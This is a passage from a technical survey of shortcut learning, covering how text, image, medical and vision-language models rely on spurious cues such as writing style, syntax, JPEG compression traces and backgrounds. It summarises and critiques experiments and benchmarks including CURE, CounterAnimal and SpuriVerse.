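Two of the benchmark's creators reused part of it in an easier form in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024), keeping only the two-star and four-star Yelp reviews. About a quarter of the two-star training reviews were in Shakespeare's style, so style alone no longer identified any rating. BERT with ordinary training reached 92.0% accuracy on average and 85.0% on its worst group. JTT and AFR raised worst-group accuracy by less than a point. Zhou and Zhu's own method, CCR, which retrains the last layer to favour features whose removal would change the prediction, raised it to 88.7%. They ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences may be chance. BERT's worst group was only seven points below its average, which suggests that the much wider gaps in the original benchmark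 are due in large part to the extreme ratings and the harder five-way task.

A stronger link between style and label had a much larger effect in a test with another rewriting model. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, had Claude Sonnet 3.5 rewrite sentences from film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In training, 90% of the positive sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were Shakespearean. BERT's accuracy on its worst group fell to about 27%, so the damage from style is not limited to texts written by Llama2-70b. The researchers argue that the strange English alone cannot explain the result, because it would have lowered accuracy on positive and negative Shakespearean sentences alike. Instead, accuracy collapsed where style and sentiment conflicted.

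In the same test, a generative classifier based on GPT-2 did worse than BERT, with a worst-group accuracy near zero. It also did worse on CivilComments. These results conflict with the earlier finding that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, including on CivilComments. Kasa and colleagues attribute the poor performance to the need to model the whole text, including its style, which makes a Shakespearean sentence improbable under a label that usually came with slang. GPT-2 and BERT differ in other ways too, but the result fits the tendency of generative classifiers to favour the most consistent features.

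Sentence structure is an even less visible cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo-2 language models to complete facts, such as the country a city belongs to. Each type of fact had its own sentence structure, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts when they were written in their usual structure, but only 40% when they were written in the structure of another type of fact.

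To test whether meaning mattered, the researchers changed key words and kept the sentence structure. When they replaced the words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. For example, "Where is Paris undefined?" would still get the answer "France". When they used random words of the same part of speech instead, the figure fell to 13%. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* describes the first result as syntax overriding semantics. That description is fair only if limited to fluent sentences, because the structure was not enough by itself to produce the answer.

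*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a related effect. The researchers tied a fixed question template to one attribute, such as a person's profession. As they strengthened this link, the model correctly answered fewer questions about people it had learned about.

### Conspicuous cues still work

Recent studies still test models with obvious cues. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes a test in which a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct" follows a solution to a mathematics problem. These tests remain useful because newer models, at least the small ones, do not ignore obvious cues.

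Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on film reviews in which negative examples were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples followed this pattern, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. A less arbitrary cue, the share of words two sentences have in common, produced gaps of only about 15 points in a test of whether one sentence follows from the other. Capitals are obvious to a reader, but they also affect every word, as a writing style does. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark does not vary how obvious a cue is independently of how much of the text it affects.

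### Topics as cues

In real reviews, the topic can become a shortcut without anyone planting it. If most reviews that mention food are positive, a classifier may treat any mention of food as praise. Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, tested this with film reviews from IMDB and Yelp reviews. They had GPT-4o assign a topic, or concept, to each review, and then measured how strongly each concept c was tied to the labels y by its mutual information:

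I(c; Y) = Σ P(c, y) × log[ P(c, y) / (P(c)·P(y)) ], summed over the labels y

This measure is zero if the concept is equally common under every label. The researchers trained models on reviews containing the concepts most strongly tied to a label, and used reviews containing the most weakly tied concepts as a second test set.

Their method, also called CURE, works on the internal representation that a pretrained language model produces for each text:

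1. Train a classifier to recognize the concept from the representation.
2. Train a small network, the content extractor, to change the representation until the concept classifier can only guess. A further network has to reconstruct the original from the result, which discourages the extractor from discarding everything else.
3. Train another network to map the original and changed representations to nearly the same point, together with a sentiment classifier that uses its output.

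With the language model RoBERTa, CURE raised accuracy on the weakly tied concepts from 78.8% to 83.5% on IMDB and from 89.3% to 91.5% on Yelp. Without the reconstruction step, accuracy on Yelp fell to 79.8%.

These improvements are encouraging but do not show how much of the original problem came from a shortcut. The second test set contains different topics, so a model could do worse on it because those topics are unfamiliar or harder. An anti-test set with the same topics and reversed sentiments would settle this. CURE also improved accuracy on the biased test set, from 88.5% to 89.7% on IMDB, so some of the benefit may come from generally better training. Although the paper calls the method unsupervised, step 1 needs concept labels. GPT-4o can supply these for topics, but someone still has to choose topics as the concept to look for.

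CURE can also run in reverse to strengthen a model's use of a concept. Kocak and colleagues argue that this makes sense where the link between concept and label will persist, as when a hospital uses a model on the same kind of records it was trained on. They also point to humour, which mostly appears in positive film reviews. It is debatable whether humour is a spurious cue or part of what makes a review positive, and GPT-4o's labels cannot show which.

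### How a cue reaches the prediction

Comparing a model's inputs and outputs can show that a cue changes a prediction, but not how. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) traced the process inside GPT-2 using actors' names in film reviews. One actor's name appeared only in positive training reviews and another's only in negative ones. Only 0.3% of the training reviews contained one of these names, but replacing the original names in test reviews with the name linked to the opposite sentiment reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3% on positive reviews and from 69.9% to 33.4% on negative ones.

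The researchers then compared runs on the same review with the planted name and with a random one. They copied one component's output at a time from one run into the other and measured how much the prediction changed. This method, path patching, identified a short route through the network. The early layers process the name and retrieve learned information about it. A few attention heads in the late layers then use this information to push the output towards one label at the position where the model makes its prediction. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, these heads in effect determine the label before the model has processed the whole review.

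To test this route, they ran the model on reviews with a random name, but replaced the activity along the route with activity from a run with the planted name. For positive reviews, this reproduced 11.0 of the 19.5 points of lost accuracy. The rest of the loss must come through other paths. Switching off the heads that respond to the names greatly reduced the effect and did little damage to other predictions.

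This works because a name sits at a known place in the text. Nobody could trace writing style the same way, since there is no single word to replace, and the experiment does not show whether style reaches the prediction through similar heads. Singh's method avoids this difficulty by looking at the representation of the whole text. It finds one direction in the model's internal features that best separates the labels and another that best separates the values of the cue, and measures how closely they align:

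alignment = |cos(label direction, cue direction)|

An alignment of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they coincide. In the models trained with capitals, alignment ended at 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma. When the cue was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:", alignment was below 0.01 for both, although a simple classifier could still read the prefix from the features. Singh concludes that a cue does harm when it is aligned with the label, and that its presence in the features is not enough.

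That distinction is useful, but low alignment does not prove that a model is safe. With the speaker prefix, Llama still had a 30-point gap between texts with and without the cue. Singh also tried penalizing alignment during training, which raised accuracy on ordinary or balanced text for both capitals and shared words. The gain was exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of model and cue, which is odd for separate experiments. Every run used the same random seed, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

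## Image cues that people cannot see or do not think to list

The camera that took a photograph and the software that saved it affect pixels across the whole image, whatever the photograph shows.

### How compression and cameras mark an image

The JPEG format divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards some of the fine detail in each. This leaves a faint grid in the pixels, from which software can estimate how strongly the image was compressed. Many JPEG files also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness, which is called chroma subsampling. Resizing also leaves regular patterns because it calculates new pixels from their neighbours. Among camera settings, the aperture affects how much of the scene is in focus, and a high ISO speed, or light sensitivity, adds noise.

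Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of image processing and camera properties in 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, or features. They trained a simple classifier to identify the processing settings from the features. With the best encoders, it was right more than 80% of the time when identifying which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had. Because the subject of a photograph could provide clues about the camera, they covered the central 95% of each picture when testing for camera properties. For every encoder trained on images with captions, the classifier still identified the camera's manufacturer from nine options more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

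These results show that the features encode the traces, but a program that uses the features might not use the traces. To show that a program uses a cue, a tester has to change only that cue and see whether the output changes. Ramos and colleagues did this with 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene through a smartphone and an older digital camera. They tested whether encoders, given one photograph, could find its partner in a collection. One encoder found nearly every partner when the other pictures in the collection came from a different type of camera than the given photograph, but fewer than 85% when they came from the same type.

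A compression trace can even give a network most of the answer. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate how far a photograph had been rotated. The usual way to make training examples is to rotate upright photographs and crop them. This also rotates the JPEG grid, so the grid's slant reveals the angle, although it cannot distinguish angles 90° apart. One network had an average error of 2.84° on test images made the same way. The error rose to 24.45° when Woehrer saved those images as JPEGs again, which added a new, upright grid over the old one.

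Two further tests confirmed that the grid was responsible. In the first, the network had to estimate the rotation of pure noise, which has no right way up. Ignoring quarter turns, its estimate was within 5° of the true angle 96.1% of the time when the noise had been heavily compressed, but only 12.9% of the time when the noise had no grid, close to the 11.1% expected by chance. In the second, Woehrer stamped a grid onto photographs at an angle 20° away from the true one. Two networks took the precise angle from the grid on 97% of the images, but they still took the rough orientation from the picture, choosing the correct quarter turn on about 90%.

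The networks that learned this shortcut mostly chose among 360 classes, one for each degree. Networks that gave the angle as a continuous value were hardly affected. Woehrer suggests that one-degree classes reward any cue that makes an estimate slightly more precise. With 1,474 training photographs, the grid made only a small difference, but with about 83,000 it determined the fine angle. Re-saving every training image after rotating it largely solved the problem. Excluding one design that trained poorly, networks trained this way followed a conflicting grid on at most 6% of images.

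### How closely the traces follow the subject

A rotated grid gives away the angle directly, whereas compression can help a network recognize a bird only if bird pictures tend to be compressed differently from others. Stojnić and colleagues measured this link with Cramér's V:

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images and k is the number of classes or the number of compression settings, whichever is smaller. χ² measures how far the counts for each combination of class and setting differ from those expected if the two were unrelated. V ranges from 0 for no link to 1 for the strongest possible link. V was 0.047 in the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes.

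In all four families of networks tested, those trained on the larger version encoded more about compression, and compression interfered more with their recognition of objects. This fits the idea that networks become more sensitive to compression when it is more strongly linked to class, but the two collections also differ in size and number of classes, so Stojnić and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They randomly assigned each of the 1,000 classes one of 22 compression settings, which combined 11 quality levels with two colour settings. Each training image received its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise.

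With this design, V is approximately equal to p, so the natural link in ImageNet is about as strong as one made by giving 5% of images their class's setting. Even at p = 100%, a rule based on the setting alone would be right only about 2% of the time, because about 45 classes share each setting.

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, at different values of p. As p rose, the network's features contained more information about compression. Its accuracy on the original test images barely changed when the link between compression and class was weak, but fell clearly when the link was strong. On test images compressed according to their class, as in training, its accuracy rose. These results show that the network used compression to recognize objects. Two transformer networks behaved similarly, and so did ResNet-50 when the planted cue was the amount of resizing.

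The experiment shows that an invisible trace can become a shortcut in a large recognition task, but not that ordinary ImageNet training loses much accuracy this way. The natural link between trace and class is at the weak end of the tested range, where planting the trace had no noticeable effect.

A more sensitive test does find an effect in networks trained on unaltered ImageNet. It classifies each test image by finding the most similar labelled images. In one run, the labelled images of the correct class have the same compression as the test image and all the others have a different one. In the other run, this is reversed. The difference in accuracy between the runs, called distraction, was 2.7 points for compression and 4.2 when the test was repeated with resizing. These arrangements are extreme, and when Ramos and colleagues assigned the settings at random, accuracy was usually only slightly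 lower than when every image had the same setting.

The link between camera and subject may be stronger in images collected from the web. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million captioned images from Re-LAION-2B that still had their camera data, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures of football, for example, tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then made three training sets of 6.4 million images each, with a V between topic and camera settings of 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) and 0.396.

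ResNet-50 was most distracted by these traces and recognized objects least well after training on the set with the strongest link. Training on the set with the weakest link gave the best recognition and tended to reduce distraction. How well camera properties could be read from the features did not follow such a clear pattern, so a test of what the networks encoded could have missed the change in what they used.

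### Why suppressing one trace weakened others

Stojnić and colleagues tried two ways of making networks less sensitive to these traces. The first randomly blurs the training images, alters their colours or converts them to greyscale. The second adds a layer to a trained network, along with a classifier that is trained to predict an image's compression setting from the layer's output. The layer is trained to reduce that classifier's accuracy to chance while keeping the features close to the originals.

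The table shows results for ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet. Distraction is in percentage points, and for cameras it comes from the test with paired photographs.

| Method | Recognition accuracy | Distraction by compression | Distraction by resizing | Distraction by camera type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Altered training images | 77.3% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
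| Added layer | 77.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Both | 76.5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The added layer was trained only on compression settings, but it also reduced the influence of resizing and camera type. Stojnić and colleagues contrast this with *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, in which reducing reliance on one cue often increased reliance on another. They suggest that networks respond to a broad class of low-level traces rather than to each one separately.

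Some of their other results support this. Planting a link between compression and class made ResNet-50's features more informative about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture. In an ordinary network, information about compression and resizing grew over the first three of five blocks of layers and then faded, but in a network trained with a strong compression link, both persisted into the deepest layers, although resizing had no planted link with the class. The traces cannot all share the same signal, however, because blurring the training images greatly reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on sensitivity to cameras.

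Simpler reasons also explain why one trace did not replace another. The added layer is trained on fixed features without class labels, so nothing in its training favors a substitute cue. The natural link between compression and class is also weak, so removing it adds little error that other cues could reduce. By contrast, both cues in UrbanCars, the data set from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, predicted the label well. A fairer comparison would link compression and resizing strongly but separately to the class, then suppress one and retrain the network on the labels.

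Altering the training images also raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on artistic versions of objects and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These gains may have little to do with camera traces, since training on grey images should help with black-and-white sketches anyway.

Training on generated images instead of photographs did not remove the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all compressed in the same way, but its distraction scores were still 2.0 for compression and 6.1 for resizing. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces traces from the photographs it was trained on.

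### Small objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

Most testers would think to check the background, but fewer would vary the size and position of the object in front of it. Objects in ImageNet are mostly near the centre and fill about half of the picture on average. To test other arrangements, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, created Hard-Spurious-ImageNet in three steps:

1. Cut out the rectangle containing the object, and use an image-editing model to fill the hole with plausible scenery.
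2. Resize the rectangle to 56, 84 or 112 pixels on each side. The whole picture is 224 pixels wide, so the object's rectangle covers about 6%, 14% or 25% of it.
3. Paste the rectangle in the centre or the top right corner, on either its own background or one from another class.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 80.2% on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

| Object size | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
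|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| 84 pixels | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 112 pixels | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

Changing the background of a centred object lowered accuracy by 34 points at the smallest size, 39 at the middle size and 17 at the largest. The background therefore matters much more when the object is small. One network recognized a goldfish at 112 pixels, but at 84 pixels it classified the goldfish as a sea lion, the class its background came from.

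The evidence about position is weaker. Fatima and colleagues conclude that networks rely more on the background when the object is far from the centre, but for this ResNet-50, changing the background reduced accuracy slightly less when the object was in the corner than when it was in the centre. Results for four other networks were mixed. Small objects in the corner were harder to recognize even on their own backgrounds, so accuracy had less room to fall.

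Backgrounds strongly associated with other classes lowered accuracy more. In a second version of the data set, the researchers placed objects from ten classes, mostly dog breeds, on backgrounds from classes that a network could often recognize from the scenery alone, such as snorkel and volleyball. ResNet-50 recognized none of the smallest objects in the corner and only 28.6% of the largest.

Higher accuracy on ordinary pictures did not guarantee higher accuracy here. A training recipe that randomly altered and mixed images raised another ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76.1% to 80.3%. But its accuracy fell from 46.6% to 36.4% on images with the largest objects placed in the corner of another class's background.

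Fatima and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 further on their data set, with and without robust training methods. In the training set, 80% of the images came from the easy groups, which are the two larger sizes on their own backgrounds. The hard groups are the two smaller sizes on other backgrounds.

| Training | Easy groups | Hard groups | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.4% | 16.5% | 43.5% |
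| Ordinary training | 74.8% | 57.6% | 65.9% |
| JTT | 60.9% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| DFR | 72.5% | 59.8% | 66.0% |

DFR, which retrains the last layer, beat ordinary training by only two points in the hard groups, far less than on Waterbirds. It lost about two points in the easy groups. JTT, which repeats examples that a first network gets wrong, did worse than ordinary training throughout. With 1,000 classes, many of the first network's mistakes probably reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a misleading background. Ordinary training on equal numbers of examples from every group reached about 62% on the hard groups, more than either method.

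Even this improvement may overstate how well the networks learned to recognize the objects. The mismatched backgrounds for each class all come from one other class. If the training and test sets use the same pairings, a network could learn the new link between background and label.

### Encoded and used cues in medical images

Medical images carry traces of the scanner, the hospital and the patient. Networks can tell chest X-rays from different hospitals apart. Models trained to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer also succeeded, but that doesn't prove that a model trained to assess arthritis uses the same information.

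Standard tests might not reveal that a model relies on cues people cannot see. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviews 33 studies, of which 97% trained their models on the same data set and only 27% tested them on data from elsewhere. A cue found only in that data set could raise scores in most of these studies without anyone noticing. The outcome a model is trained to predict can also introduce cues unrelated to the disease. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median score, but the review notes that surgery also depends on factors such as access to care.

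*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating what a medical model encodes from what it uses. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept such as sex or age from the model's features. A probe can succeed just because the concept is correlated with the correct answer in the test data. ICON analyzes all the listed concepts and the correct answer together, and divides the variation in each layer's features into a share for each concept, a share for the correct answer and an unexplained remainder. If two concepts explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the stronger one.

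Researchers tested ICON on networks that classify skin lesions, using an artificial microscope-lens mark. One network never saw the mark in training, so it could not have learned to associate the mark with cancer. As the researchers added the mark to more of the melanomas in the test data, the probe's estimate of the mark's importance reached up to 12% of the total, while ICON's estimate was less than 1% in the last two layers. Another network was trained with the mark on 40% of the melanomas. Both networks encoded the mark in their early layers, but it persisted to the final output only in the second.

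ICON also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Rane and colleagues trained a network to identify binge drinkers from brain scans of middle-aged and older people, and it was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on a smaller sample in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The smaller sample may explain part of the drop, but the result suggests that the scans offered little evidence of drinking apart from signs of the person's sex.

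In a network that estimated age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status highest among concepts other than age. Further tests found no evidence that the estimate depended on employment once age and the other concepts were taken into account. ICON attributed 77% of the variation in the estimates to true age and left 22% unexplained. That remainder could include a cue missing from the list or a listed concept encoded in a complex way, and the method cannot distinguish the two. Assigning shared variation to the stronger concept reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a weaker cue that the network uses.

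Intervening on the cue gives more direct evidence. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared pictures from Waterbirds and UrbanCars with versions from which they had removed or replaced a cue. They measured its effect as

effect = score for the predicted class with the cue − score for that class without it

The researchers kept only the pictures where the cue had a clearly positive effect, which showed that the network used it. They then ran each original picture through the network and, at one layer at a time, replaced the features at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue. In early layers, this largely undid the cue's effect. From about 60% of the way through the network, it typically no longer did, because the cue's influence had spread to other features. An auditor who examined only the cue's original location in a late layer could therefore wrongly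 conclude that the network ignored the cue.

Like the tracing of actors' names in GPT-2, this method needs a cue in a known place, so it would not work for compression. A tester can still re-save the whole image at different compression settings and compare the predictions, but only if someone has thought of compression as a possible cue.

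## Whether larger and better pretrained models escape the problem

Most of the experiments so far used small networks or gave a pretrained network a heavily biased training set. Pretraining on a large part of the web might protect a model in two ways. It can teach the model to extract the core feature before it sees the biased data, so that it no longer learns an easy cue first. It can also weaken accidental correlations, because those that hold in one collection of photographs often don't hold in a larger, more varied one.

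Several results support this optimism. Qiu, Kuang and Goel found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to the cues they had planted. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues compared two versions of CLIP without training either on the test data. The larger version had higher worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds (83.6% versus 72.9%) and UrbanCars (87.2% versus 64.8%). *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers do, and that larger versions do better still. CLIP did much worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when a picture contained writing.

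The second argument only works for correlations specific to one data set. Most photographs of polar bears, whatever their source, show them on snow, so collecting more photographs does not weaken the correlation. Pretraining should therefore help least with cues that also appear in the pretraining data.

### Better on word overlap, worse on toxic comments

RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, has almost the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer on about ten times as much text. Comparing the two therefore mostly tests the effect of pretraining. In *UNMASK*, a paper on finding shortcuts automatically, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) gave both models ordinary training on the same two tasks, three times each.

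One task was MultiNLI, where a second sentence that shares many words with the first is unusually likely to follow from it. In HANS, a test set for this cue, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, but the second follows from the first only half the time, so a model that relies entirely on word overlap scores 50%. BERT scored 52.4% and RoBERTa 74.5%.

The pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow come in three kinds. The examples here are invented.

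| Second sentence | Example | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the words in another order | "The judge thanked the lawyer." / "The lawyer thanked the judge." | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Copies an unbroken stretch of words | "The judge near the lawyer laughed." / "The lawyer laughed." | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Copies a whole clause | "If the judge slept, the lawyer left." / "The judge slept." | 5.3% | 40.7% |

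BERT almost always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. RoBERTa did better on all three kinds of example, but it was still wrong more than half the time when the second sentence was a stretch or clause copied from the first. Its overall score is higher because it includes the half of the test where word overlap gives the correct answer.

Ravuru and Srivastava also edited cues out of MultiNLI pairs and measured how the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they tested and RoBERTa on six. The four cues RoBERTa did not rely on were rare combinations of words, each present in less than 5% of the contradictions. RoBERTa still relied on word overlap and negation, which are much more common.

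The other task was CivilComments, where comments that mention certain demographic groups are more often toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava divided the test comments into 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels. On this task RoBERTa, the better pretrained model, did worse than BERT, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.7% compared with 59.0%. The difference is larger than the variation between runs, but each model was run only three times.

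One plausible reason for the reversal is that HANS questions have definite answers that depend on grammar, and a model learns a lot of grammar from pretraining on more text. Toxicity, however, is partly a matter of opinion, and people attack the same groups elsewhere on the web, so more pretraining need not help a model distinguish mentions of a group from hostility toward it. This fits Sreekumar and Boddeti's finding that larger networks relied more on a cue when no rule based on the core feature could be perfectly accurate.

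Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that better pretrained models may absorb the identity cue more deeply, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they retrained only the last layer on balanced groups, RoBERTa reached 72.1% and BERT 71.8%. RoBERTa's features were evidently good enough to match BERT's, but ordinary training made poorer use of them.

Worst-group accuracy may also reflect more than the identity cue. The hardest group after ordinary training was toxic comments that mention Christians, so the most serious failure was missing toxicity. Toxic comments are a small minority of the data, and a model that rarely labeled comments toxic would do badly on this group even if mentions of religion had no effect on its predictions.

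### The dispute over CLIP

CLIP earned its reputation for robustness on variants of the ImageNet test set, where it lost much less accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, objected that researchers had designed those variants around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. They built a test set around CLIP's weaknesses instead, called CounterAnimal:

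1. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, removed the unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand.
2. They ran one version of CLIP on the photographs and kept 45 kinds of animal for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds.
3. For each animal, they put the background with the highest accuracy in an easy set and the one with the lowest in a hard set.

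This version of CLIP recognized 97.6% of the polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Every other version tested also did worse on the hard set than on the easy one. In the table, B, L and bigG are image networks of increasing size, and the last column is the error rate on the hard set divided by the error rate on the easy set.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
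|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 (used to select the photographs) | 400 million captioned images | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP B/16 | 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| CLIP B/16 | 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| CLIP L/14 | 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP bigG/14 | 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP L/14 | 1 billion, carefully filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
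| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks and better data reduce the problem, while more data alone does not. The table shows this in percentage points, but the ratio of hard-set errors to easy-set errors barely changes. The largest CLIP made less than half as many errors on the easy set as the B/16 version trained on the same data, yet it still made nearly twice as many errors on the hard set as on the easy set. Scale made CLIP a better classifier in general, but it is less clear that scale made it less dependent on the background. Wang and colleagues do report that their conclusions still held under a measure that adjusts for accuracy on the easy set.

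An earlier result also casts doubt on the value of simply adding training data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) found that a CLIP model trained on 400 million captioned images was more sensitive to the backgrounds in Waterbirds than a modified version trained on 12 million.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why CLIP's training method would not prevent shortcuts. If captions that mention polar bears nearly always come with snowy pictures, CLIP can match captions to pictures partly by the snow. Their proof covers linear networks with one core feature and one almost perfectly predictive cue. In a supporting experiment, they trained CLIP further on pictures of objects whose background colour matched the class 80% of the time. CLIP's own training method gave no more protection than ordinary training.

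Their comparison with ImageNet networks is weaker. The project's website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, states that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP, while the paper limits the claim to the cues in CounterAnimal. The photographs were put in the hard set because a CLIP model failed on them, so that limit is necessary. The ImageNet networks had also been trained to recognize these exact classes. CounterAnimal therefore cannot show which kind of model is more robust, for the same reason that the ImageNet variants could not.

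Photographs selected with one model can still reveal weaknesses that other models share. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images with and without typical spurious cues. The models tended to lose the most accuracy on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. The paper also found that CLIP lost much of its robustness when researchers trained a new last layer on ImageNet, so later training may remove the protection that pretraining provides.

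Two replies question whether the background explains the drop on CounterAnimal at all. Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each animal, enlarged it and placed it on plain grey. For a large CLIP model, the gap between the easy and hard sets shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of the gap remained without the background, so many of the hard photographs must be harder for other reasons, such as the animal's pose. Enlarging the animals may also have removed differences in size, so the background may explain less than the 6.5-point reduction. In a second test the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this is weak evidence because that model still received the whole picture along with an outline of the animal.

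*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) traced CLIP's errors to parts of the picture by blocking the network's attention to one region at a time and measuring how much this weakened the picture's match with the predicted class. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background was the main influence in only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors. Such errors affected about 2.0% of all the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so they account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

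This method probably undercounts the influence of the background. A forest could cause a model to confuse a jaguar with a cheetah even if most of the evidence came from the animal, and the method would count that error as caused by the animal. Agarwal and colleagues changed the backgrounds directly, using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 scenes each, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. The drop ranged from almost nothing for a few classes to more than 50 points for three. Some of the loss may come from flaws in the edited images.

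These tests make it likely that CLIP uses backgrounds, but less than the drop on CounterAnimal suggests. *SwordBench* (2026) still gives the simpler reading, presenting the drop as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background.

### Cues found through a model's own mistakes

CounterAnimal covers only backgrounds. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for a wider range of cues by starting from the mistakes of GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024 that answers questions about pictures. The result is a benchmark called SpuriVerse, which they made in five steps:

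1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and collected the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors came from a spurious correlation and what the cue was. This left 1,717 questions.
3. Two members of the team reviewed these and accepted 194.
4. For each question, they generated ten pictures that contained the cue and ten that did not, with the same correct answer in all of them. If the question was about the weather, for instance, both sets might show a sunny street, but only one would include a person with an umbrella.
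5. They kept a question if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 questions, each with its own cue.

The fourth step, a counterfactual edit, makes SpuriVerse more convincing than a plain list of errors. But the threshold in the fifth step is quite low, because with ten pictures in each set, 30 points is a difference of three pictures. A model that was right half the time regardless of the cue would reach that threshold by chance about 13% of the time, and there were three models to try. Chance cannot easily explain why 124 of 194 questions passed, but some of the 124 cues may have little effect.

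"Spurious" also has a broad meaning here. In about a third of the questions, the misleading cue was an object that often appears with the wrong answer, such as ski poles carried by someone who was walking. In a slightly larger share, the most prominent thing in the picture distracted the model. Another example, a mannequin mistaken for a person, may just be a difficult picture. Nobody checked how often these cues appeared with the wrong answers in the models' training data.

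Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original questions, the 1,240 generated pictures with the cue, and 1,240 ordinary questions drawn at random from the same benchmarks. Random guessing would score 40.7%. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
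|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 25.3% | 29.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 36.7% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 33.1% | 45.0% | 80.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 28.7% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 71.3% |
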